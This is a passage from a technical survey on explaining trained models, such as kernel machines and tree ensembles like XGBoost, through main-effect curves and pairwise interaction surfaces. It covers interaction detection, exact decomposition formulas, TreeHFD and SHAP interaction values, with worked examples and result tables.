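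| Trained model | R² of model against true function | R² of function tree against model | Main differences from true function |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, regression | 0.98 | 0.98 | Few |
| Random forest, regression | 0.97 | 0.997 | Weaker interaction among x₄, x₅ and x₆; several spurious three-way interactions |
| XGBoost, classification (log-odds) | 0.85 | 0.96 | Weaker interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃; spurious main effects, pairs and three-way interactions |

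The function tree reproduces the forest's output almost perfectly, so the spurious interactions are probably real features of the forest, even though they are absent from the function that generated the data. A pairwise surrogate cannot include them, whichever pairs the analyst chooses. Friedman warns that very strong correlations can make main effects and interactions impossible to separate. He recommends checking a doubtful interaction by refitting without it and comparing the errors.

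### Sorting interactions by their shape

A product of two curves is easier to read than a general surface, so it helps to know which interactions have that form. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, propose a method that looks for interactions with one variable at a time, say x₁:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals.
2. Take each row's difference in output across its interval, as for accumulated local effects, and divide it by the interval's width. This gives the model's local slope in x₁.
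3. Within each interval, fit an additive model to the slopes, with one curve for each of the other variables.

If x₁ had no interactions, every row in an interval would have the same slope. A non-flat curve for x₂ therefore suggests that x₂ interacts with x₁. SAILS applies an F-test to each curve and combines the results across intervals. The test assumes random noise, which a trained model's outputs lack, so Heiß and colleagues treat the p-values as a rough guide.

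Comparing the curves across intervals then shows the type of interaction.

| Type | Example | Slope in x₁ | Curves across intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₂ | Identical |
| Product-separable | x₁²x₄ | 2x₁x₄ | Same shape, different heights |
| Other | sin(πx₁x₆) | πx₆ cos(πx₁x₆) | Different shapes |

SAILS checks for a linear interaction by fitting a single curve to the curves from all the intervals and requiring an R² of at least 0.9. To check for a product, it first divides each curve by its value at a reference point.

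Heiß and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 points from a function of nine variables, in which x₁ interacts with five of the other eight. They repeated each test 30 times. These main tests used the true function in place of a trained model, so the correct answers were known.

| Setting | Detecting interactions | Identifying linear ones | Identifying products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs, pairwise interactions only | Very few errors | Perfect | Perfect |
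| Correlations with x₁ of up to 0.85 | Still reliable | Perfect, with slightly lower scores | Failed for correlated variables |
| Independent inputs, x₁x₂x₃ added | Still reliable | Little affected | None found |
| Two more complex higher-order terms added | Slightly more false positives | None found | None found |

The check for products fails when the variables are correlated, because each interval then contains a different range of the other variable. Centring a curve over that range shifts it by a different amount in each interval, so the ratios no longer match. For the variable with a correlation of 0.85, no reference point lay within the range of every interval, so the score could not be calculated.

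Heiß and colleagues suggest treating a poor fit of the additive models to the slopes as a warning of higher-order interactions. In their simulations, the average R² was 1.000 even when such interactions were present. Each additive model had eight curves with seven building blocks each, but each of the 19 intervals held only about 53 rows, so the model could fit almost any set of slopes. Checking the fit on held-out rows would be a better test.

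On real data, detecting interactions did little to shorten the list of candidate pairs. In an XGBoost model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, SAILS found that solar radiation interacted with all six other variables, with p-values below 10⁻⁹. None of these interactions passed the checks for a linear or product form, though the interaction with wind speed came close to a product form, with a score of 0.889. An analyst would still need a measure of interaction strength to choose among them.

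### Interactions without main effects

A common shortcut is to look for main effects first and consider only pairs in which both variables have one. *Convex hierarchical testing of interactions* (2012) describes this strategy and proposes a looser version, in which at least one of the two variables must have a main effect. If six of 20 variables have main effects, the strict rule leaves 15 pairs to check instead of 190.

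Both rules miss the interaction in XOR, which has one surface and no curves, as in the synthetic task of Walters and colleagues. An additive surrogate has an R² of 0 on XOR, and adding the surface raises it to 1. The strict rule also excludes the interaction between x₁ and x₃ in the Ishigami function, because x₃ has no main effect. This exclusion lowers the share of variance the surrogate explains by 0.24.

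The H-statistic, FAST and mixed differences all detect XOR because they use both variables together. A function tree can miss it because the tree has to start with a function of one variable, and no such function reduces the error. Friedman's simulated functions do not test this case, since every interaction in them includes a variable with a main effect.

Lou and colleagues compared FAST with choosing pairs by the strength of their variables' main effects. On a classification dataset with about 5,000 variables, they added 1,000 pairs to an additive model trained on the labels. The error rate was 2.9% with FAST, 3.1% and 3.4% with two rules based on main effects, and 3.5% with random pairs. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence against choosing pairs by main effects.

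### Correlated variables and false pairs

When variables are correlated, FAST can give a good score to a pair that does not interact in the model. Suppose the model f contains x₁x₂, and x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂. In the real data, x₁x₃ is nearly equal to x₁x₂, so both pairs score well even if f ignores x₃. Lou and colleagues tested this with two variables whose correlation was 0.95. FAST selected a false pair, but its weight quickly shrank when they fitted all the selected surfaces together. Mixed differences can also help identify false pairs, because they are exactly zero for any pair that includes a variable f does not depend on.

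Correlation can also make a main effect look like an interaction. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, x₁² is almost the same as x₁x₂, and a model trained on the data may learn either. Inglis and colleagues trained a random forest on data in which x₄ and x₅ did not interact but had a correlation of about 0.92. The numerator of H still showed a moderate interaction between them. *REPID* (2022) warns that correlation can bias H. Because H is computed from partial dependence, a large value may also reflect predictions on unrealistic inputs.

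A trained model sometimes uses a variable that is only correlated with one in the true interaction. Gao and Sun generated data with one true interaction and added a noisy copy of each of its two variables, correlated at 0.9 with the original. With XGBoost, their method, LENS, found the true pair and two false ones in 19 of 20 runs. The false pairs had about a seventh of the true pair's strength, and XGBoost had learned them consistently from separate samples. With a neural network, LENS found only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. A faithful surrogate of the XGBoost model would include the false pairs if they were strong enough to matter.

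### Interactions learned from noise

A trained model contains at least a slight interaction for nearly every pair, because training also fits noise. To find out which interactions reflect more than noise, Friedman and Popescu generate artificial outcomes from an additive model, retrain the full model on them and recalculate H. Repeating this shows how large H can be when the data contain no interactions. LENS instead trains two models on separate parts of the data. It keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces enough of the first model's interaction surface and the reproduced part exceeds 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions.

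On French motor insurance data, the first model's strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The fifth strongest was between vehicle age and region, and the second model reproduced only 3% of it. An actuary designing a new tariff should leave out the age-region interaction, but an auditor explaining the first model's predictions should consider including it, because it affects those predictions whether or not it reflects real risk.

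## Computing effects from a kernel machine's formula

An analyst who has a kernel machine's weights, stored points and kernel can often calculate its effects exactly. Averaging the machine's outputs over query rows only estimates these effects, with sampling error.

### Product kernels and independent inputs

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), is a product kernel, which means that it is a product of one factor per variable. The squared distance is a sum over the variables, and the exponential turns this sum into a product:

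K(x, x′) = Πⱼ kⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ), where kⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ) = exp(−γ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

When the inputs are independent, the mean of a product is the product of the means. Let mᵢⱼ = E[kⱼ(Xⱼ, xᵢⱼ)] be the mean of the j-th factor for stored point i. The partial dependence is then

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ kⱼ(xⱼ, xᵢⱼ) Πₖ≠ⱼ mᵢₖ,

where b is the constant that most kernel machines add. Each variable that the analyst averages out contributes only one number per stored point.

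Writing every factor as mᵢⱼ + (kⱼ − mᵢⱼ) and multiplying out gives the whole functional ANOVA decomposition. The main effects and pairwise interactions are

fⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ (kⱼ − mᵢⱼ) Πₖ≠ⱼ mᵢₖ,

fⱼₖ = Σᵢ wᵢ (kⱼ − mᵢⱼ)(kₖ − mᵢₖ) Πₗ≠ⱼ,ₖ mᵢₗ.

Each bracket averages zero over its own variable, as the decomposition requires.

The means have explicit formulas for normal and uniform inputs. For any other distribution, the analyst can average kⱼ over the values in column j of the data. With 1,000 rows and eight columns, this takes 8,000 kernel evaluations per stored point. The result is the exact average over all 10²⁴ rows that combine one value from each column.

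### A machine with two stored points

Suppose a machine has γ = ½ and two stored points, (1, 1) with weight 1 and (−1, −1) with weight −1, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. With p(t) = exp(−(t − 1)²/2) and q(t) = exp(−(t + 1)²/2), its output is

f(x) = p(x₁)p(x₂) − q(x₁)q(x₂).

For a standard normal X, E[exp(−(X − z)²/2)] = exp(−z²/4)/√2. This gives the same mean, m = 0.551, for z = 1 and z = −1. The constant is m² − m² = 0, and the other terms are

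f₁(x₁) = 0.551 [p(x₁) − q(x₁)],

f₂(x₂) = 0.551 [p(x₂) − q(x₂)],

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [p(x₁) − m][p(x₂) − m] − [q(x₁) − m][q(x₂) − m].

The variances also have explicit formulas because the product of two Gaussian factors is another Gaussian. Each main effect has a variance of 0.122 and the whole function has a variance of 0.252, so the order-1 share is 0.97.

Changing the second weight from −1 to 1 reduces the order-1 share to 0.37, although the kernel and the stored points are the same. The table shows the terms of both machines at two inputs, and rounding causes small differences in the sums.

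| Weights | Input | Constant | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.029 | 0.982 |
| 1 and −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.476 | −0.476 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 0.607 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.374 | 1.018 |
| 1 and 1 | (1, −1) | 0.607 | 0.019 | 0.019 | −0.373 | 0.271 |

When the two stored points have opposite weights, the output rises from one point to the other, and a sum of two curves, one for each variable, can describe most of that rise. When the weights are equal, the output is high near both points, where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and such a sum cannot describe this pattern.

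### Polynomial kernels and correlated inputs

A polynomial kernel is not a product kernel, but a machine that uses one is simply a polynomial. With two variables, d = 2 and γ = c = 1, the kernel expands to

(1 + x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)² = 1 + 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′ + x₁²x₁′² + x₂²x₂′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′.

Summing over the stored points gives six coefficients, however many points there are. For example, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 2Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ₁xᵢ₂. Vinge and McKelvey likewise show in *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels* that such models consist of terms related to the statistical moments of the support vectors (the stored points with non-zero weights).

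Bastian and Rabitz use this expansion to decompose the machine when the inputs are correlated:

1. Expand the kernel into monomials, which are products of powers of the variables, such as x₁² or x₁x₂.
2. Take each set of variables in turn, from the smallest to the largest. From its monomials, subtract whatever the terms for its subsets can reproduce under the data distribution. The remainders are hierarchically orthogonal.
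3. Solve a linear system for the weights at which these rebuilt terms add up to the original expression.
4. Add together the terms that involve the same variables, which gives one curve per variable and one surface per pair.

They write the system for the kernel's coefficients, but it is easier to follow for the coefficients of a finished polynomial. Take the earlier example, 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.5. Step 2 turns the monomial x₁x₂ into

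x₁x₂ − 0.5 − 0.4(x₁² − 1) − 0.4(x₂² − 1).

Only this term contains x₁x₂, so its weight must be 1. It also contains −0.4x₁², which is not in the original polynomial, so the rebuilt term x₁² − 1 must have a weight of 0.4 to cancel it. The main effect of x₁ is therefore x₁ + 0.4(x₁² − 1), which matches the earlier derivation by hand.

Bastian and Rabitz tested the construction on this function with 1,000 data points and a correlation of 0.5. They compared its main effect for x₁ with that of an ANOVA kernel, which ignores the correlation. Their construction followed the exact curve more closely. However, they compared only one curve of a simple function and plotted it without reporting a numerical error. The result is also expected from the algebra, since a decomposition that treats the inputs as independent gives the straight line x₁.

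Bastian and Rabitz call their general approach a wrapper, but this version needs the trained model's kernel, weights and stored points, not just its outputs.

### Kernels that are additive by design

An ANOVA kernel has the form Πⱼ (1 + kⱼ). For two variables, this expands to 1 + k₁ + k₂ + k₁k₂, so a machine trained with it is a sum of a constant, two curves and a surface. The curves are main effects only if they average to zero, which an ordinary Gaussian kernel for kⱼ does not ensure. *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis* (2011) solves this by building the kernel from one-variable kernels whose functions all average to zero.

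Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, used a related kernel that has a separate weight for each order of interaction, and found an efficient way to sum its exponentially many terms. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, combined the two ideas in what they call the orthogonal additive kernel. It replaces each one-variable kernel k with

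k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − m(x)m(x′)/M,

where m(x) = E[k(x, X)] and M = E[m(X)]. Averaging k̃ over x gives m(x′) − m(x′) = 0. For the kernel and inputs of the two-point example, the formula becomes exp(−(x − x′)²/2) − (√3/2) exp(−(x² + x′²)/4).

To show why the constraint matters, Lu and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes with and without it to noisy samples of x₁² − 2x₂ + cos(3x₁) sin(5x₂). Without the constraint, nine runs from different starting points ended in three different solutions. In the one they plotted, the interaction surface included part of the parabola in x₁ and part of the straight line in x₂. With the constraint, all nine runs reached the same solution and recovered the correct terms.

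The constraint also reduced the number of terms. On the pumadyn dataset, which has eight input variables, Duvenaud and colleagues' model needed an eight-way interaction. Two curves and one surface accounted for over 99% of the orthogonal version's variance, and it predicted equally well. On five million simulated particle collisions, ten curves and surfaces captured 96% of the variance. The full pairwise model had an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.867 for the best neural network.

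The table gives average test results over 24 regression and 29 classification datasets. Apart from the Gaussian process, the competing models used their software's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved their results.

| Model | Regression error (lower is better) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal additive Gaussian process | 0.475 | 0.872 |
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 0.478 | 0.859 |
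| Support vector machine | 0.484 | 0.857 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.455 | 0.870 |
| Neural network | 0.445 | 0.863 |

Refitting with an additive kernel produces a new machine with different weights and predictions. If the analyst trains it on the labels, as Lu and colleagues did, its plots describe only the new machine. Training it on the original machine's outputs instead makes it a surrogate for the original.

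The method assumes independent inputs, which Lu and colleagues list as a limitation. They transform each continuous variable to make it roughly normal so that the explicit formulas apply. In *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compute the constraint from the training data instead of assuming a distribution, and extend the method to models whose output is a curve.

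### Nomograms for support vector machines

A nomogram is a chart for calculating a prediction by hand. Each variable has a scale that converts its value into points. The reader adds up the points and looks up the total on a final scale. *Nomograms for visualizing support vector machines* (Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues, 2005) draws such charts for support vector machines and uses a logistic regression to convert the machine's score into a probability. The method needs a kernel that splits into parts with one or two variables each.

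In *Explaining Support Vector Machines* (2016), Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues adapted nomograms to machines with ordinary kernels. They used colour bars for single variables and colour maps for pairs, and dropped the parts of the formula that involve three or more variables. The chart is exact for linear kernels, for polynomial kernels of degree 2 and for any machine with only two inputs. In other cases, they compared the shortened formula with the full one before trusting the chart.

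The table shows how often the two formulas gave the same class on the training data. The circles and checkerboard datasets each have two relevant variables and one irrelevant one.

| Data | Kernel | Same class |
|---|---|---|
| Two circles | Gaussian, γ = 2 | 41% |
| Two circles | Gaussian, γ = 1/128 | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Gaussian, γ = 1/16 | 56% |
| Checkerboard | Polynomial, degree 4 | 99% |
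| Iris flowers | Gaussian, γ = 1/32 | 98% |
| Diabetes | Gaussian, γ = 1/128 | 100% |

The poor result for the first circles machine does not mean that it relied on a three-way interaction. For a Gaussian kernel, Van Belle and colleagues expand the exponential as a Taylor series and sort its terms by variable. The terms for one variable sum to kⱼ − 1, and those for a pair sum to (kⱼ − 1)(kₖ − 1). The method subtracts 1 from each factor, whereas the ANOVA formulas subtract the factor's mean.

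With γ = 2, the factor kⱼ is only 0.14 for two points that differ by one unit in variable j, so kⱼ − 1 is often close to −1. The part for all three variables is then nearly the negative of the surface for x₁ and x₂. Van Belle and colleagues found a correlation of −0.993 between the two. Dropping the three-way part therefore removes a term that cancels most of that surface.

This error can grow quickly with the number of variables. A stored point that is far from the input in all seven variables should contribute almost nothing, but the shortened formula gives it 1 − 7 + 21 = 15 times its weight. The diabetes data have seven variables, but the kernel was so wide that a difference of two units in one variable still gave a factor of 0.97. Centring the factors on their means should work better for narrow kernels, because it gives curves and surfaces with the smallest possible mean squared error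 when the inputs are independent.

Van Belle and colleagues recommend choosing the widest kernel or the lowest polynomial degree among settings that predict equally well. A modeller can follow this advice before training, but an auditor cannot, because the machine they have to explain is already trained with fixed settings.

### Exact Shapley values

A variable's Shapley value for one prediction is its own main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that includes it. With 50 variables, each appears in about 563 trillion of these terms, so most software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows how to calculate the values exactly for product kernels.

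Their algorithm multiplies out (1 + k₁s)(1 + k₂s)(1 + k₃s)… one bracket at a time. In the result, the coefficient of s² is the sum of all products of two different k's, the coefficient of s³ is the sum of all products of three, and so on, so the algorithm gets all these sums without listing the subsets. The time to compute all the Shapley values is proportional to the number of stored points and grows with the square of the number of variables.

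Mohammadi and colleagues used the exact values to measure the error of a sampling method on support vector machines. With ten variables and 200 sampled subsets, the relative error summed over the variables was about 0.005. With 50 variables, it was above 9 for 200 subsets and still above 1 for 10,000. In a separate test with 50 variables, the exact calculation took just over two seconds per prediction, while sampling methods took about 30 seconds for 500 subsets.

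These values are exact if leaving a variable out means setting its kernel factor to 1, as if the input matched every stored point on that variable. No real input can do this if the stored points differ there. The table compares this definition with averaging for the two-point machine with weights 1 and −1, at the input (1, 0), where the output is 0.524.

| Quantity | Averaging the variable out | Setting its factor to 1 |
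|---|---|---|
| Term for x₁ | 0.476 | 0.865 |
| Term for x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.048 | −0.340 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.500 | 0.695 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.024 | −0.170 |

The two definitions give opposite signs for the effect of x₂ on the prediction. Setting the factor to 1 requires no reference distribution, but the resulting terms are not the main effects and interactions of the functional ANOVA decomposition. For independent inputs, an analyst can compute the averaged version with the same shortcut and about the same amount of computation, using brackets of the form (mⱼ + kⱼs).

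*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) applies the shortcut to Gaussian processes with the orthogonal additive kernel, where the terms do average zero. With 22 variables, its algorithm took 0.62 seconds, while adding up the terms directly took over 2,600 seconds. The algorithm handled 100 variables in a few seconds. It also gives the uncertainty of each Shapley value. For one building in a dataset on energy use, two variables had similar average Shapley values, but one was much more uncertain.

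Shapley values are not needed to draw a pairwise surrogate, because the formulas for fⱼ and fⱼₖ give each curve and surface directly.

### Where the formula does not help

Some common kernels, such as the sigmoid kernel and any Matérn kernel that depends on Euclidean distance, are neither product kernels nor polynomials. Averaging out several variables then requires averaging over all of them jointly, and this average generally has no simple formula. The analyst can still query the machine and average its outputs.

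When inputs are correlated, the mean of a product no longer equals the product of the means, but the formula still makes partial dependence easier to compute. For each stored point, the analyst averages the product of the other variables' factors over the real rows. This average, cᵢⱼ, does not depend on xⱼ, so the whole curve is b + Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢⱼ kⱼ(xⱼ, xᵢⱼ), with no further averaging for each point on the plot. With correlated inputs, partial dependence curves generally do not give the best additive surrogate, so an analyst who wants that surrogate has to fit a regression to the machine's outputs.

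The formulas decompose the machine's score, not a probability calculated from it. If the probability comes from a logistic regression on the score, the analyst can decompose its log-odds just by rescaling the terms.

An auditor who can only query the machine can't use the formulas, which require its weights and stored points. A company may refuse to release these because the stored points are records from its training data. The auditor then has to estimate the effects from the machine's outputs, as Walters and colleagues did for support vector machines. A polynomial kernel is an exception if the auditor knows its degree and can see the raw score. A polynomial of degree 3 in eight variables has 165 coefficients, so 165 well-chosen queries are enough to recover it exactly.

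## Computing effects from the structure of a tree ensemble

An analyst with access to a tree ensemble's splits and leaf values can calculate its effects from them, much as they could calculate a kernel machine's effects from its weights and stored points. The structure of a shallow ensemble also shows directly which interactions the model can contain.

### A leaf is a product of conditions

An input reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path from the root. The ensemble is therefore a sum over leaves,

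f(x) = Σₘ vₘ Πⱼ 1[xⱼ lies in interval j of leaf m],

where vₘ is the value of leaf m times the weight of its tree, the product runs over the variables on the path, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a path splits on the same variable several times, the conditions combine into one interval.

A tree of depth d has at most d different variables on any path, so it contains no interaction of more than d variables. Boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, already form an additive model, and boosted trees of depth two form a pairwise model. A deeper tree is also pairwise if no path uses more than two variables.

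A tree that returns 4 when x₁ > a and x₂ > b, and 0 otherwise, has the formula 4·1[x₁ > a]·1[x₂ > b]. If the two conditions are independent and each holds for half of the inputs, the mean output is 1. The mean rises to 2 when x₁ > a and falls to 0 otherwise, so the main effect of x₁ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The main effect of x₂ is the same, with x₂ > b as the condition. The interaction is what remains of the output after subtracting the mean and both main effects.

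| Conditions met | Output | Constant | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ > a only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ > b only | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each of the three terms has a variance of 1, so the best additive surrogate has an R² of 2/3. This figure depends on how often the conditions hold. The maximum R² is 0.95 if each holds for 90% of inputs but only 0.18 if each holds for 10%, so most of the variance from a leaf that few inputs reach comes from the interaction.

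A leaf with d independent conditions that each hold half the time contributes equal variance to each of 2ᵈ − 1 terms. For d = 6, the main effects account for only 10% of the leaf's variance, and main effects and pairs together account for a third. Whole trees are usually much closer to additive, because the interactions of different leaves can cancel. For example, if the tree above returned 2 when both conditions held, 1 when only one held and 0 when neither did, it would have no interaction.

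### Partial dependence from the leaves

The leaf formula also gives exact partial dependence. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, write the sample partial dependence of a tree as a sum over its leaves. If the fixed variables meet a leaf's conditions on them, the leaf contributes its value times the fraction of data rows that meet its conditions on the averaged-out variables. Otherwise it contributes zero. In the example, the partial dependence at any x₁ above a is 4 times the fraction of rows with x₂ > b.

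Friedman proposed a popular shortcut in 2001 that sends the input down the tree. At a split on an averaged-out variable, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortcut can give the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated, however large the sample, and that it can give different answers for two trees with identical predictions.

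For example, suppose that in the two-condition tree 40% of rows meet both conditions, 40% meet neither, and 10% meet each condition alone. Half of all rows have x₂ > b, so the partial dependence for x₁ > a is 2. If the tree splits on x₂ first, the shortcut weights the two branches equally and also gives 2. If the tree splits on x₁ first, the shortcut uses only rows with x₁ > a, of which 80% have x₂ > b, and gives the conditional mean, 3.2. In a large ensemble with different split orders, the shortcut produces a mixture of partial dependence and conditional mean.

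### Exact conversion of shallow ensembles

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, convert a shallow ensemble into curves and surfaces without any approximation:

1. Sort the leaves by the set of variables on their paths. Add up all the leaves that use only xⱼ to get a raw curve, and all the leaves that use only xⱼ and xₖ to get a raw surface.
2. Purify the surfaces with Lengerich and colleagues' procedure, which moves any main effects they contain into the curves.
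3. Calculate each variable's Shapley value for a prediction from its curve and its equal share of each interaction.

A variable with N thresholds has a curve with N + 1 constant pieces, so the computer can store each curve as a list and each surface as a table. For the two-condition tree, step 1 puts the whole output into the surface and leaves both curves flat. Step 2 then produces the curves in the table above.

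Yang and colleagues trained XGBoost models with different maximum depths. The Friedman data come from a known function of ten variables, with five main effects and one pairwise interaction. The table gives test results averaged over ten repetitions.

| Maximum depth | Friedman data, error | Bike rentals, error | Taiwanese credit defaults, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 0.772 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.774 |
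| 3 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.775 |

Trees of depth two performed best on the Friedman data and only slightly worse than the best depth on the other two datasets. A modeller training a new model can therefore often choose one that converts exactly into curves and surfaces, but an auditor has to work with the model they are given.

An exact conversion can still produce too many plots to read. The depth-two model for the Friedman data has 10 curves and 45 surfaces. To prune such a model, Yang and colleagues treat each term as an input to a linear model with a lasso penalty, which removes weak terms. They then add or drop terms one at a time according to how much each improves the predictions, and refit the remaining coefficients without the penalty. On the Friedman data, the lasso left five curves and one surface, which are the terms in the true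 function, and pruning lowered the test error from about 0.51 to 0.43. On the credit data, they first required some curves to only rise or only fall. Pruning then reduced the model from 18 curves and 97 surfaces to 15 curves and 24 surfaces, and the AUC stayed at about 0.772.

Pruning is less useful for models of depth three. On the bike rental data, Yang and colleagues report that 8 main effects, 37 pairwise interactions and 46 three-way interactions remained. Eight variables form only 28 pairs, so the pairwise count must be wrong, but the pruned model was clearly still too large to read.

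This pruning uses the true labels, as does PRiSM, the classifier-extraction method of Walters and colleagues. An analyst who wants to explain the original ensemble should therefore replace the labels with the ensemble's outputs.

### TreeHFD for deeper trees and correlated inputs

Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, estimates the functional ANOVA decomposition of a trained ensemble when the inputs are correlated. The algorithm, TreeHFD, needs the trees and a sample of input rows, but no formula for the input distribution. It works on one tree at a time:

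1. Collect every threshold at which the tree splits each variable. The thresholds divide each variable's range into intervals, and the intervals of two variables divide the plane into rectangular cells.
2. Give each curve one unknown value per interval and each surface one unknown value per cell. Include a pair only if its two variables occur together on some path.
3. Choose the values by least squares, with two kinds of error to minimise. One is the difference between the tree's output and the sum of the terms on the data rows. The other is any departure from zero in the averages that hierarchical orthogonality requires to be zero, such as a surface's average over x₂ within each interval of x₁.
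4. Add up the curves and surfaces of all the trees.

For the two-condition tree with the correlated frequencies above, the solution is a constant of 1.6, two curves that each run from −1 to 1, and a surface that is 0.4 when both conditions hold or neither does and −1.6 when only one does. The interaction accounts for 0.64 of the total variance of 3.84, so the best additive surrogate has an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for independent conditions.

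The grid in step 1 is finer than the tree's own leaves, so some cells contain no data. TreeHFD gives each empty cell the value of its largest non-empty neighbour. Combining the thresholds of all the trees into one grid would leave far more cells empty, so the algorithm treats each tree separately.

Bénard proves that each tree has exactly one decomposition of this form, and that within a tree every interaction is uncorrelated with its own main effects. For the sum of the trees, this holds only approximately, because each tree has its own grid. The error is small if the density of the data varies little within cells. A variable that a tree never uses gets no term from that tree, even if it is strongly correlated with variables the tree does use, whereas conditional means can give such a variable a term.

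Bénard also proves that the estimates converge to the true decomposition as the number of rows grows. The proof requires the algorithm to include interactions up to the full depth of the trees, but the default setting stops at pairs. The proof therefore doesn't cover the default setting for trees deeper than two, and its accuracy there has to be tested empirically.

Bénard applied TreeHFD to XGBoost models of nine public datasets with 4 to 81 variables. Curves for single variables and surfaces for pairs were enough to explain all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance of the model's output. They reproduced 99% of the variance on California house prices and 97% on bike rentals, compared with 86% and 92% for the simple polynomial estimator of Ferrere and colleagues. Each study trained its own XGBoost models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the shortfall in the earlier figures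 came from the polynomials rather than from higher-order interactions.

A low error does not show that the output is divided correctly between curves and surfaces. To test the division, Bénard used six normal variables with correlations of 0.5 and the function

sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

Its exact terms are known; for example, the curve for x₃ is 0.4(x₃² − 1), as in the earlier worked example. With an XGBoost model trained on 5,000 noisy points, the mean squared error was at most 0.02 for each curve and 0.04 for each of the two surfaces, whose true variance is 0.45. With a random forest limited to depth ten, the errors rose to 0.15 for the curve of x₁ and to 0.10 and 0.29 for the surfaces. These errors include the ensembles' own fitting errors, so they overstate the error in explaining the ensembles.

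*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* compares TreeHFD with its own exact formula on XGBoost models of depth two with 2 to 10 variables. Both methods reproduced the models perfectly and gave nearly the same main effects. TreeHFD satisfied the orthogonality conditions only approximately, with deviations below 0.01.

### Shapley interaction values for trees

Software that computes Shapley values for trees can also calculate another set of pairwise terms, so many analysts already have access to them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced these terms, called SHAP interaction values, which form a table for each prediction. The diagonal holds the main effects. Each pair's interaction is split equally between the pair's two off-diagonal cells, and each row adds up to one variable's Shapley value.

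If the model has no interactions above order two and the inputs are independent, the table contains the functional ANOVA terms evaluated at one input. Plotting the diagonal value for x₁ against x₁ over many rows then gives the main-effect curve. If either condition fails, the values can differ from the ANOVA terms.

Three-way interactions have no cell of their own, so the method adds half of each three-way term to each of its three pairs and subtracts a sixth of it from each of its three main effects, which keeps the total unchanged. The "main effect" of x₁ then depends on other variables too, so plotting it against x₁ gives a cloud of points instead of a curve. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the calculation to interactions of any order. If the analyst includes every order that the trees contain, there are no higher-order terms left to redistribute.

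Correlation also matters. By default, the software uses TreeSHAP, which averages out variables by following the tree's branches, so its values have the problem that Liu and colleagues identified. Bénard measured the consequences using the XGBoost models of the six-variable function. The table gives the mean squared error of each TreeSHAP surface against three exact decompositions, with TreeHFD in the first row for comparison.

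| Estimate | Exact terms used for comparison | Surface for x₁ and x₂ | Surface for x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | Functional ANOVA | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP | Functional ANOVA | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| TreeSHAP | Terms based on partial dependence | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| TreeSHAP | Terms based on conditional means | 0.68 | 0.60 |

TreeSHAP came closest to the functional ANOVA terms, which surprised Bénard because it was not designed to estimate them. Its estimate was still poor, with an error of 0.35 compared with 0.45 for a flat surface. More data did not help TreeSHAP, whose total error over all terms stayed at about 1.2 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 points, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

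On California house prices, the variance of the TreeSHAP interaction between latitude and longitude was 16% of the model's output variance. For TreeHFD it was 4%, because TreeHFD assigned the rest to the single-variable curves. Its longitude curve has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which the TreeSHAP plot barely shows. On bike rentals, the two methods gave similar patterns, but the TreeSHAP values were noisier.

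### Bastian and Rabitz's tests

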